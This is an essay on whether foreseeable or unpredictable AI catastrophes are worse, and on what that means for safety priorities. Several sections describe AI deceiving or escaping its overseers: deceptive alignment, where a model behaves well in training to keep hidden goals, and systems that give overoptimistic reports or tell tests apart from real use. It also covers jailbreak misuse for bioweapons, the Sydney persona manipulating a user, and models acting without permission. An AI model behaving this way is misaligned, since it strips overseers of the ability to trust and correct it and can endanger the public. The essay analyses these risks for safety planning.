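# Foreseeable and unpredictable AI catastrophes: which is judged worse, and what that means for preparation

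## Two disasters with the same death toll

A catastrophe is foreseeable if someone could have described its general course beforehand, with reasonable effort and the knowledge then available, and unpredictable if almost nobody could have. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) recounts how legal writers have relied on foreseeability for at least a century and a half to settle hard cases about injuries, contracts and crimes. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies now release systems whose behaviour they can only partly predict. If one disaster of each kind did the same damage, people would disagree about which was worse, partly because "worse" can mean different things.

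Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. The first is the ignored warning. Before an AI developer releases a new language model, testers with no training in biology ask it how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, and it gives them correct help with the steps where novices usually fail. The company's managers read the testers' report, decide that a delay would lose the market to a competitor, and release the model unchanged. Eight months later, a small group uses it to start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people.

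The other disaster, the overnight ability, involves a different developer, whose model passes every safety test known in the field. The company then installs a routine update, which also passes. That night the model gains an ability that no analyst had described, and by morning 10,000 people are dead. The example can't specify the ability, because an ability that a writer can name in advance is no longer undescribed.

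Both cases are fictional, but each has some basis in fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, says that several developers found in 2025 that their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Unlike the managers in the ignored warning, those developers added safeguards before release. Their tests also gave weaker evidence than a test that demonstrates a danger. The report also warns that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that results on tests before release do not reliably predict risk in use. One reason is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real deployment. Because that danger is already documented, a disaster resulting from it would be foreseeable even if every test had missed it. The overnight ability is a more extreme case of unpredictability.

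### What "worse" can mean

Someone who asks which disaster is worse may be asking about the badness of the outcome, meaning the amount of harm regardless of fault. They may instead be asking about blame, or how far people are at fault for causing the harm or failing to prevent it. Or they may be asking about priority, which is how much effort a danger deserves before anything has happened.

Psychologists have found reason to distinguish the first two. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the research, notes that people can call almost anything bad, including a broken leg or an unfunny joke, but blame requires an agent. When the harm was unintended, people ask whether the agent could have prevented it and should have. "Could have" covers both the ability to foresee the outcome and the physical power to change it. If the answers are yes, Malle finds, blame can be substantial even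 for an accident. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise hold that judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment differ in how much they depend on the agent's mental state and how much on the act's consequences.

By these criteria, the managers in the ignored warning are easy to blame. They knew what the model could do, they had the power to hold it back, and few people would deny that they had a duty to. A court would probably agree that they knew. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper on fault in AI systems, notes that a manufacturer's internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of the hazards it knew of or could have known of, and argues that an AI developer cannot plead ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. The developer in the overnight ability has no such records. It may still deserve some blame for releasing a model it understood so poorly,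 but that charge is vaguer and would apply to most of the industry. *AI x risk approximately ordered by embarassment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an idea close to this sense of blame when it ranks AI scenarios by how embarrassing it would be to let them happen.

Priority concerns disasters that have not happened yet, so there are no deaths to count and nobody to blame. It depends on how likely a danger is, how large it is, and how much further effort would reduce either. Regulators set priorities whenever they divide a budget. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to identify the risks, sort them by seriousness, and spend in proportion. Fry objects that some AI technologies do not fit this method because nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm. That need not lower their priority. According to an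 article in Lawfare, policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks.

A person can consistently give different answers to the three questions. Suppose an official has read the inquiries into both disasters. She thinks the outcomes were equally bad, since 10,000 people died in each. She blames the managers in the ignored warning far more than anyone in the overnight ability. But she would spend next year's safety budget on research into failures that nobody has described, because a new law already requires developers to act on test results and more money there would achieve little.

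Each of her answers rests on different facts, so new facts can change one answer without changing the others. If a colleague turned out to have hidden the testers' write-up from the managers, the managers would be less to blame, but the death toll would be the same. If parliament repealed the new law, she would move the money back to known dangers, but this wouldn't change who was to blame for the past. A second official might agree with her about the outcomes and the blame but still refuse to fund her research, because he doubts that money can do anything about a danger nobody can identify.

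The equal death toll makes the two outcomes equally bad only if harm is measured without regard to fault. Some people feel that dying through another person's carelessness is worse for the victim than dying through bad luck. On that view, the outcomes differ because blame is part of what makes an outcome bad.

### Degrees of foreseeability

The two invented cases are near opposite ends of a scale of foreseeability, and most real dangers fall between them. The easiest events to foresee are those with a known probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic AI risk, gives the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is. They don't yet know how often a given dose causes it, but trials can measure that.

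Other events are easy to describe, but nobody can say how probable they are. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight reserved "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. In a passage that Burgin quotes, Knight distinguishes the two by whether people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics.

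A United States government programme, for example, asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, so there are no statistics for estimating how often one will. Some economists would say that a probability exists anyway, because a person's willingness to bet on the attack reveals one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the standard economic view in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and maintains that Knightian uncertainty is real. Betting does produce a number for the Atlanta bomb, but that number reflects the bettor's own judgement, and another bettor with the same evidence may give a very different one.

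The hardest case is a scenario that no analyst has yet described, because there is no event to attach a number to. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into the unimagined, the imagined and the observed, and argue that unimagined catastrophes are the distinctive problem with the most advanced AI.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call the general condition "limited awareness". They illustrate it with a conservationist who wants to rid the land of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She allows for two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus or it does not. It never occurs to her that the moth might turn to native plants and become a pest itself. (When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s it did destroy the cactus. Some of the country's other imported pest controls ended badly.)

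Steele and Stefánsson count both a momentary lapse of attention and the lack of any concept for the danger as limited awareness. We need to separate the two when judging whether a harm was foreseeable. If a colleague could easily have pointed out the conservationist's mistake, the harm was foreseeable, even though she failed to foresee it.

### Who is looking, and how closely

Foreseeability also depends on the observer. Scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, but the idea became widely known only in the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson note that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. A few scientists of the day could have described the danger, but the people choosing between coal and water power could hardly have been expected to foresee it.

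*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts this dependence on the observer into mathematical form. Its example is a set of six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's failures follow the bends in the road, so anyone who knows how winding a route is can predict them. Another's follow the fog. For two more, a forecaster needs to know about both bends and fog, and for the last two no simple rule based on either seems to work. The paper then defines the unpredictability $Q$ of a system's performance, which in simplified notation is

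$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}, v)\right]$$

Here $v$ is how well the system performs, $\hat{p}$ is a probability forecast of that performance, and $S$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast misses. $F_b$ is the set of forecasting methods available on a budget $b$ of data, computing power and time. $Q$ is the average penalty under the best of these methods. A bigger budget can lower $Q$, but sometimes only to a limit above zero. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even the perfect forecast has an average squared error of 0.21. Two observers with different budgets can disagree about whether a failure is predictable and both be right. The formula assumes that somebody has already chosen what to measure, such as safe arrival, so it is of little use against a harm that nobody thought to measure.

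It leaves open whose budget should count. For legal liability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* counts harm as predictable if "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted it, whether or not the designers could. Taken literally, that would include a test that needed ten years and half the company's revenue. A standard of reasonable cost is less strict for developers, but people can disagree about what is reasonable when thousands of lives are at stake.

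The level of detail in the description matters at least as much. Witt and Savige report that legal critics commonly complain that almost any event is foreseeable if described generally and unforeseeable if described precisely. Their main illustration is a string of accidents on the Buffalo River in January 1959. Ice and a swollen current tore a 500-foot grain ship from its moorings. It struck a second ship, and the two drifted downriver into a drawbridge, where they got stuck and dammed the river. Water and ice backed up and flooded industrial sites for three miles upstream. Nobody would have predicted that sequence, though anyone could have foreseen that a badly moored ship in an icy current would hit something.

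The overnight ability can be redescribed in the same way. If it is described as "an advanced AI system does something its makers did not expect", people have been predicting it for years. A prediction that broad gives an engineer nothing specific to test for, which is why the definition of a foreseeable catastrophe requires the disaster's general course to be predictable. How much detail a "general course" needs is a matter of judgment, and people who want to blame or excuse a developer will be tempted to choose the level that suits them.

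### Foreseeable is not the same as preventable

People often say "foreseeable and preventable" in one breath, but a harm can be either one without the other.

| | Someone could have prevented it | Nobody could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | A driver who knows the brakes are worn puts off the repair and hits a cyclist. | A hailstorm, forecast the day before, flattens a field of unripe wheat. |
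| **Unforeseeable** | A ship breaks loose in Buffalo and sets off a chain of accidents that floods the riverside. | A disease new to medicine kills its first patient before any doctor has described it. |

The wheat farmer can't prevent hail, though insurance will reduce his loss. The Buffalo flood, by contrast, was a freak event, but ordinary care at any of several points would have prevented it. The shipowner and the dock owner had not secured the grain ship properly. The second ship's keeper had left his station to watch television, and the drawbridge operator had left early for a tavern. Proper moorings and a bridge operator at his post are routine precautions, and they would have worked here even if no one had imagined the flood.

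The ignored warning belongs with the worn brakes. The testers could foresee the harm but had no control over the release, while the managers controlled the release and could foresee the harm from the write-up. The overnight ability belongs in the bottom row, but the story doesn't include enough detail to choose a column. Most of the victims might have lived if the developer had sent the update to one small region first, or had been able to shut down every copy of the model within minutes. But if the new ability made all such measures ineffective, nothing would have saved them. Two people who make different assumptions about this may reach opposite verdicts on which disaster is worse and mistakenly think they disagree about predictability.

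Some people think the foreseeable catastrophe is worse because people knew about the danger, or could easily have known, and let it happen. Others think the unpredictable one is worse because nobody can prepare for a danger they can't describe, and because when it strikes, it leaves everyone wondering what other dangers exist. Still others don't think foreseeability matters in itself, and consider only the harm and the chance of preventing it.

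## The view that the foreseeable catastrophe is worse

Ten thousand people die in each of the two invented disasters, but in the ignored-warning case the managers read a description of the danger and decided to go ahead. People who think the foreseeable catastrophe is worse count that decision as a wrong in addition to the deaths, because the managers put market share ahead of the public's safety, which nobody did in the overnight-ability case. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly failed to avoid, rests on a similar idea.

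Supporters of this view also point out that the managers could have saved everyone just by holding the model back until it had working safeguards. A death that an easy precaution would have prevented seems more of a waste than one that no known precaution would have stopped. The fault may also persist after the disaster, because a company that shelved one warning for commercial reasons will have the same reasons to shelve the next.

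This reasoning covers only dangers that people could both foresee and prevent, so it doesn't apply to the forecast hailstorm. It is most convincing as a claim about blame, and it supports judging the outcome itself worse only if blame counts as part of the harm. To argue that foreseeable dangers deserve priority, its supporters also need to show that work on those dangers does more good than work elsewhere.

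### Five scenarios ranked by embarrassment

Alex Lawsen's 2023 LessWrong ranking of AI scenarios by embarrassment applies this way of thinking in detail. Lawsen, who has worked as an AI grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, included only disasters that could plausibly kill 90% or more of the world's population. The scenarios are therefore roughly equal in scale, and they differ in how foolish humanity would look for letting each one happen.

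Lawsen admits that embarrassment is a subjective and slightly unserious measure for such stakes. He uses it because it draws attention to things that an analysis of incentives can miss, such as the fact that people sometimes fail to solve easy problems at the first attempt. He also points out that where one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone in a position to make it, not just to most people. Suppose 1,000 people could each make the mistake, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of seeing the danger. The chance that all of them see it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

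The most embarrassing scenario on the list is the misuse of predictive models, such as language models, which learn by predicting text. In this scenario, terrorists need less expertise as the models get better at science, and eventually someone uses one to carry out a catastrophic attack. The attacker might use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, or run his own copy of the model after its developer published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a thief stole them. This would threaten humanity as a whole only if wider scientific knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, and if an attainable level of knowledge is enough for an attack on that scale. Lawsen suspects that both are true.

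Lawsen writes that if the foreseeable catastrophe is what kills us, "we weren't even trying". The large developers can see the danger, and work they are already doing should prevent it, even if that work helps with nothing else. He can imagine them failing only for bad reasons. They might race so hard that they skip testing, reject every restriction on a model as "woke", or be so sure that models aren't really intelligent that they think it silly to guard their scientific abilities.

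Failing to prevent a foreseeable AI catastrophe has become harder to excuse since 2023, because developers whose 2025 tests couldn't rule out that their models could help someone make biological weapons now know of the danger. They added safeguards, so it would no longer be fair to say that nobody was trying. But those safeguards don't protect against models from less careful companies.

In Lawsen's next scenario, a model plays a dangerous character. Models are trained on human writing, and humans sometimes get angry and do terrible things, especially when provoked. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a user's marriage. He imagines the public getting used to such incidents and concluding that the models are harmless because they aren't really human, until one of them carries out a huge cyberattack or talks people into terrorism.

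Lawsen thinks jailbreaks were not very frightening in 2023 partly because the output read like fiction, where a hacker's code doesn't have to work. The danger is greater when a model predicts what a real hacker would type, because that code does have to work. Developers want models to distinguish fact from fiction because that makes them useful, so ordinary commercial progress will tend to increase this danger.

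He finds this scenario about as embarrassing as misuse, since smaller incidents should give plenty of warning. The embarrassment depends partly on whose conduct is being judged. A developer that fails to notice users with openly violent plans has neglected the basics, but it can't easily foresee every accident when many people online are experimenting with its model. The person whose experiment causes the accident has less of an excuse. One reader of the ranking suggested an even sillier version, in which an employee of a leading company connects its newest model to a program that pranksters have told to destroy the world. The employee only wants to show people on Twitter that AI risks are overblown.

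The third scenario is a failure of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Developers reward models for results that human judges approve of, but the judges can assess only short-term results. The models do well, so people hand over more and more of the economy and government to them. Lawsen describes several ways this could go wrong. Automated companies might pursue profit until they have used up the farmland and drinking water that people need. The systems might learn to make everything look good to the humans watching. Or a war or pandemic might put many systems at once into conditions they never encountered in training, while their human supervisors are busy or ill.

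People would struggle to switch such systems off, because any company or country that gave them up would fall behind those that kept them. Lawsen is more worried that nobody would see the need to switch them off in time. A system's progress reports can be too optimistic even if it isn't plotting anything.

He compares this failure to climate change, because both combine short-term thinking with an inability to act together. But the AI failure is somewhat less embarrassing, because the stories might be wrong. A society run by systems that seek human approval might be fine, whereas no reasonable person still disputes that carbon emissions warm the planet. Lawsen adds that when experts disagree like this, the most optimistic person with the power to make the decision is, in practice, the one who makes it.

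The fourth scenario is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that this serves some goal of its own. This requires the model to be able to plan, and to know that it is in training, before its goals match the ones its developers intended. It then scores well by acting as they wish. Training changes a model only in ways that improve its score, and a model that pretends well scores as high as one with the intended goals, so the mistaken goal survives. Until the model no longer needed to pretend, people would see fewer accidents than in the oversight scenario and conclude that things were going well.

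Lawsen judges this scenario "Not terribly" embarrassing, because most people reasonably want strong evidence of harm before they make large sacrifices to prevent it, and here the evidence would be thin. Someone defending the developers could argue, he writes, that they had trained their models not to misbehave, that only toy models had deceived anyone, and that researchers had built those models' overseers to be easy to fool. The defender could add that the deception disappeared as the models improved, so it made sense to think that they had finally become smart enough to understand what people wanted.

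Two years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had described almost the same inference as a disgrace. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2021 discussion with Bensinger and Tallinn, he suggested that a deceptive model might plot openly for a while before realising that it should hide the plot from its operators. He expected that when the visible plotting stopped, the operators would congratulate themselves on their latest training fix or, worse, assume that the model "just got smart enough to be nice". He called this tendency the Law of Undignified Failure.

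So the two writers would assign very different amounts of blame for the same disaster. They disagree partly about whether the disappearance of a warning sign is good news, and I think this shows how much calling a disaster "unforeseeable" can depend on what people were willing to infer. Lawsen's defence would also be weaker today than in 2023, because models have become better at telling tests from real use, and a model needs that kind of ability to behave well only when its behaviour affects its score.

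The last scenario on the list is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design and its abilities grow faster than anyone can respond. One system might end up with no rivals. Lawsen thinks this would look much like deceptive alignment from the outside, since in both cases a system that seemed safe suddenly becomes uncontrollable. If developers had working plans for oversight and had tried hard to detect deception, but the oversight went from extremely reliable to useless overnight, he thinks humanity wouldn't have done so badly, though it would owe an apology to Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who had said that nothing would work.

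As that apology implies, somebody had described even the least embarrassing disaster on the list in advance. Lawsen's ranking therefore does not directly compare foreseeable catastrophes with ones nobody had described. Further down the list, the evidence people would have had to ignore is weaker, and fewer people would have had to ignore it.

### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the argument was sincere. According to the reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky argued that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment (getting AI systems to want what people intend) is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. It says he also argued that people should still do whatever most increases the log odds of survival,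 by aiming for a dignified death.

The log odds of an event with probability $p$, measured in bits, are

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, it gains only a tenth of a percentage point, but the odds double, so the log odds rise by about one bit. If the chance were already 50%, the same gain would add less than a hundredth of a bit. Yudkowsky believed that humanity's chance of survival was so low that even excellent work would barely change it. Counting progress in bits gave people a reason to keep going without pretending that they would probably win.

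Dignity here is mainly a rule about what to prioritize. An act is dignified to the extent that it improves the odds of survival, and Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dignity means accepting death calmly. He also argued that it rules out comforting assumptions. Someone who says "if this plan can't work we're dead anyway, so let's assume it works" is no longer reasoning about the real world, and will probably make several more such assumptions. Dignity also rules out lying to keep up morale, because people who need to coordinate later must be able to believe one another.

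Dignity in this sense can conflict with blame. Yudkowsky considered it more dignified for humanity if an AI project's managers received a serious warning and overrode it for plausible reasons than if nobody had tried to produce one. By that standard, the ignored warning reflects better on humanity than the overnight ability, because at least somebody ran the tests, though it reflects worse on the managers. Someone who calls the foreseeable catastrophe more shameful has to say who should be ashamed, since the managers overrode testers who had done their job.

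*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects to Yudkowsky's slogan without disputing his underlying estimate. It argues that even if he is right about the danger and the log odds, the phrase is depressing and would make some people work less well. (In card games, "outs" are the draws that would still let a losing player win.)

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputed the estimate itself. He argued in 2023, under the heading "success without dignity", that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the small community working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought aligning systems of roughly human ability might be fairly easy. Developers could train some AI systems to look for dangerous behaviour in others, or attack their own models with hostile inputs to find faults before release. Companies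 might do much of this for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. Safe systems could then help people study and contain more powerful ones.

Karnofsky expected efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, with standards that could be gamed and reckless people inside even the best companies. He thinks most human successes look that way, including the eradication of smallpox. Precautions with serious flaws may still prevent a catastrophe.

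If Karnofsky is right, humanity could behave embarrassingly and survive, which weakens one argument for Lawsen's side, that disgraceful conduct makes disaster nearly certain. Yet Karnofsky's position supports routine precautions more than Yudkowsky's does. He thinks every small improvement helps, including dull work on security, standards and relations with regulators, and he suspects that some people prefer to believe in a single intellectual breakthrough because they dislike that kind of work. MIRI itself moved some way in this direction in 2024, when it said that policy and communications would probably rank above research in its future work.

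### Alarm that people can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that anyone who can predict being more alarmed later should usually be more alarmed now. He noticed that each time a new AI model appeared, people who had not been worried became worried, even when they had fully expected a model that good. His argument is a reason to distrust the common defence after a disaster that the danger hadn't seemed real at the time.

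His argument uses the Bayesian rule that a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

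Someone who holds these expectations but says "10%" today is inconsistent. Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because the future model is only an idea to them, and they don't feel its danger until they can use it. He compares them to young men who go to war knowing trenches are unpleasant but with no sense of what that means.

The rule also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. If your probability is $p$, the chance that it will ever reach $x$ times $p$ can be at most $1/x$. Otherwise those futures alone would bring the average above $p$. A person who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%. He should have thought there was at most a 0.01% chance that evidence would ever raise his estimate to 0.2%.

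Carlsmith applied the test to himself. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists, so he was in effect predicting that he would look at machines more capable than humans and feel 92% sure there would be no catastrophe. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

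The argument has exceptions. For example, passengers on a riverboat might face an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. They therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise their risk to 10%. They can expect to become more worried without making a mistake, but their worry should grow only a little. If a passenger's estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears, that passenger didn't really believe the earlier figures.

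Future fear can also be unreliable. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that the plane will feel more dangerous after take-off, but that expectation is no reason to raise their estimate of the risk beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this, but generally trusts his later self more about AI, because that self will have seen more.

If Carlsmith is right, more catastrophes are foreseeable than it seems, because many people who say afterward that they couldn't have known will have had the information but not felt it. He ends by imagining how people will look back on what they did with the time they had, and thinks the word "shame" may apply. He also suspects that if the danger turns out to be a fantasy, those who spent years on it will have been actively foolish, not just unlucky.

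### Obvious failures first

For anyone deciding what to work on, the view suggests preventing the obvious failures first. Lawsen doesn't go that far. He says he is only asking people to notice which problems might arise, not to solve them in order. But Yudkowsky, who is known for emphasizing the hard problems, has supplied a good argument for starting with the easy ones.

In a 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky described what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. People usually fail at one of the many boring points in a problem, before they reach the interesting part where they like to imagine failing. For example, a start-up worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then collapses because it couldn't hire enough programmers to build the app. Yudkowsky thought he had made a related error by concentrating on self-improvement as the way AI might become powerful and overlooking the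 duller possibility that developers would get rapid progress by using far more computing power.

People also cannot count on early accidents to force them to take precautions. Covid-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans when Yudkowsky spoke with Bensinger and Tallinn, and he saw little sign that American institutions had treated it as a warning to prepare for something worse. Lawsen worries more narrowly that people may fix only the specific problem exposed by a warning shot, a smaller failure that shows a larger one is possible. For example, a chatbot that threatens people might prompt developers to prevent such threats without addressing terrorists' use of the same models.

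Critics reply that easy problems tend to get solved anyway, and the hard ones then kill everyone. Lawsen expected this objection, especially on LessWrong, and has some sympathy with it. He compares the critics' worry to walking a tightrope across the Grand Canyon without practice, which he agrees would be an undignified way to die. But he thinks it would be even more embarrassing to fall at the first step because nobody had tied one end of the rope properly. In his analogy, the walker neglects the knots because checking them, instead of staring at the drop, feels like refusing to face reality.

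The comparison is a good one for showing that both tasks are necessary. It doesn't settle how to divide the effort between them. Suppose an easy danger has probability $a$ of killing everyone and a hard danger, arriving later, has probability $b$. The chance of surviving both is

$$(1-a)(1-b)$$

If the easy danger ($a$) is 30% and the hard danger ($b$) is 90%, the chance of survival is 7%. Removing the easy danger raises it to 10%, while reducing the hard danger from 90% to 80% raises it to 14%, so a pessimist about the hard danger has a reason to work on it even if progress is slow. If $b$ is instead 10%, the chance of survival starts at 63%. Removing the easy danger then raises it to 90%, while removing the hard one raises it only to 70%. Removing the easy danger therefore helps most when we are likely to survive the hard one.

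The critics' argument therefore depends on the hard problems being very hard, and opinion on that has shifted. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. The article itself warns that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Still, if such researchers are even partly right, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from misuse and carelessness, which strengthens the case for guarding against foreseeable failures.

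The critics have the stronger argument on timing, however. In *AGI Ruin A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that people must align a highly capable AI on the "first critical try", without the simple and reliable methods that later generations would discover. He doesn't claim that this is impossible. As an example of how slowly such methods emerge, he notes that neural network researchers spent decades using a complicated and fragile mathematical function when a far simpler one would have worked much better. If the hard problems need decades of that kind of learning, researchers can't put them off until the easy ones are finished.

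That is a reason to start early on the hard problems, but it doesn't excuse a developer who neglects the easy ones. Much of the work also calls for different people. A security engineer who protects a model's weights from theft would not usually be solving deceptive alignment otherwise. Where the two kinds of work compete for money or the attention of senior staff, there is some reason to think obscure dangers have an advantage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. When nobody can analyse a danger, people stay as alarmed as they first were, because nobody can show that the alarm was mistaken.

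### Whether embarrassment measures the harm

Some readers will object that embarrassment might reveal our vanity but doesn't measure the harm. People killed in Lawsen's first scenario are harmed no more than people killed in his last, so embarrassment seems a strange way to decide which disaster is worse.

This objection seems right to me about how bad the outcome is, unless carelessness adds to what the victims suffer. It fails as an objection about blame, because blame is supposed to be about the people who acted. A supporter of the view can also answer that embarrassment is useful for setting priorities. We are usually embarrassed by failures that we could have avoided with little effort or money, so a list of embarrassing failures is also a rough guide to which precautions are good value.

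The list is only rough. A catastrophe is more embarrassing when the right action was more obvious, but an obvious action may still be expensive or difficult. Lawsen compares the oversight scenario to climate change, which is embarrassing and has been very expensive to deal with. People can see what needs doing and still fail to do it because each country or company would rather the others paid. Misuse looks inexpensive for a single developer to prevent, but if every capable model must have good safeguards, someone also has to persuade or force the most reckless developer to add them.

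A more serious problem arises when embarrassment guides decisions in advance. People who fear it can protect themselves by preventing the disaster or by preparing a good excuse, and the excuse is often easier. A developer might spend nearly all its safety budget on the dangers for which the public would blame it most, and almost nothing on deceptive alignment, because it could use the speech Lawsen wrote for the defence afterwards. Yudkowsky's version of dignity avoids this problem, since a good excuse doesn't improve the odds of survival, but it does so by giving up the idea that blame should set priorities.

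## The view that the unpredictable catastrophe is worse

Those who think the unpredictable catastrophe is worse usually begin with the victims, to whom it makes no difference whether the developer has a good excuse. In the overnight-ability case, nobody had warned the victims or built a defence, and nobody knew what to look for when the deaths began.

Few writers defend this view outright, but the screenwriter Jesus Diaz comes close in a 2023 Fast Company article. He argues that people should fear the AI disaster they can't imagine, because nobody can prevent it. He is less worried about disasters people can picture, such as a machine taking over the missile system, because "if we can imagine them, we can also ward them off". Diaz points out that image generators already respond to a prompt with thousands of images that no person would have thought of, and he expects that a hostile AI could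 search just as inventively for ways to kill us.

Most other writers argue for only one premise of this view, either that surprises do more damage or that an AI disaster would probably be a surprise. They don't compare an unpredictable disaster with a foreseeable one of the same size.

### Why surprises do more damage

The most obvious reason is that people don't build defences against what they don't expect. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about uncertainty, argues this in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. His "Black Swans" are events that lie outside normal expectations, have an extreme impact, and seem explainable afterwards. He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 could happen only because nobody took the possibility seriously the day before. If they had, fighter planes would have been circling over New York, and cockpits would have had locked, bulletproof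 doors. He also argues that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, fewer would have lived on the coasts it hit, and there would have been a warning system.

A wave hits the same coast whether or not anyone expects it, but hijackers choose their target. Taleb admits that if the cockpit doors had been locked, "Something else might have taken place." He also mentions that France built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler's army went around it. An AI system trying to escape its overseers would be more like the hijackers than the wave, because it would look for a weakness the overseers hadn't thought of. So the argument from missing defences is stronger for deceptive systems than for accidents.

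Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), an article about risk in emerging markets, similarly claims that nobody could have written an insurance contract against the September 11 attacks the day before, because nobody could have predicted them. But many commercial property policies at the time covered any cause of damage that they didn't exclude. Insurers had not thought to exclude terrorism and paid out tens of billions of dollars, which shows that a defence can sometimes work against a danger its designers never imagined.

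People also tend to notice unexpected dangers late. The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, ozone levels over two Antarctic research stations had been falling every spring since the mid-1970s, but British scientists did not report the loss until 1985.

Finally, it is impossible to say how large a disaster might be when nobody can describe it in advance. *The Unknowable Catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares developing AI to playing Russian roulette for a large prize. If a player knows that one chamber in 100 is loaded, the risk is 1%. With AI, the player doesn't know how many chambers or bullets there are, or what kind of bullets they are, and so can't choose the right protection, such as a bulletproof vest or a sheet of lead. The post concludes that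 humanity should not play, because nobody can weigh the prize against a risk they can't estimate.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The gun might have a million chambers, and turning down the prize might also cause deaths in ways nobody can estimate. The post's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that losing would mean extinction. A known one-in-100 chance of extinction would also be a strong reason not to play.

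### The "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that if AI turns out badly, it will probably do so in an unpredictable way. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he sorts the bad outcomes into several families. Four are familiar: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, the concentration of power in a few hands, and a shift of global power to authoritarian countries. He calls the fifth the "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine to produce a disaster and no single event or cause is responsible. Barak compares it to the First World War, which none of the parties intended to become a four-year global conflict.

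Barak says the hot mess is unpredictable by its nature, but he sketches one way it could happen. It begins with large job losses, which people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public opinion turns against the technology, data centre construction slows, and computing power runs short. AI companies reserve what they have for their most profitable customers, which widens the gap between people with access to computing power and people without. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage.

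The US government panics, bars all new models from general release, and wants the computing power for itself. Only the AI companies' own researchers and the national security agencies then use the best models. Rumours spread about what these models can do, and one or two incidents of a model acting in the outside world without permission seem to confirm them. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme to build more powerful ones. The two countries end up in a race like the one to build the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one of them believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

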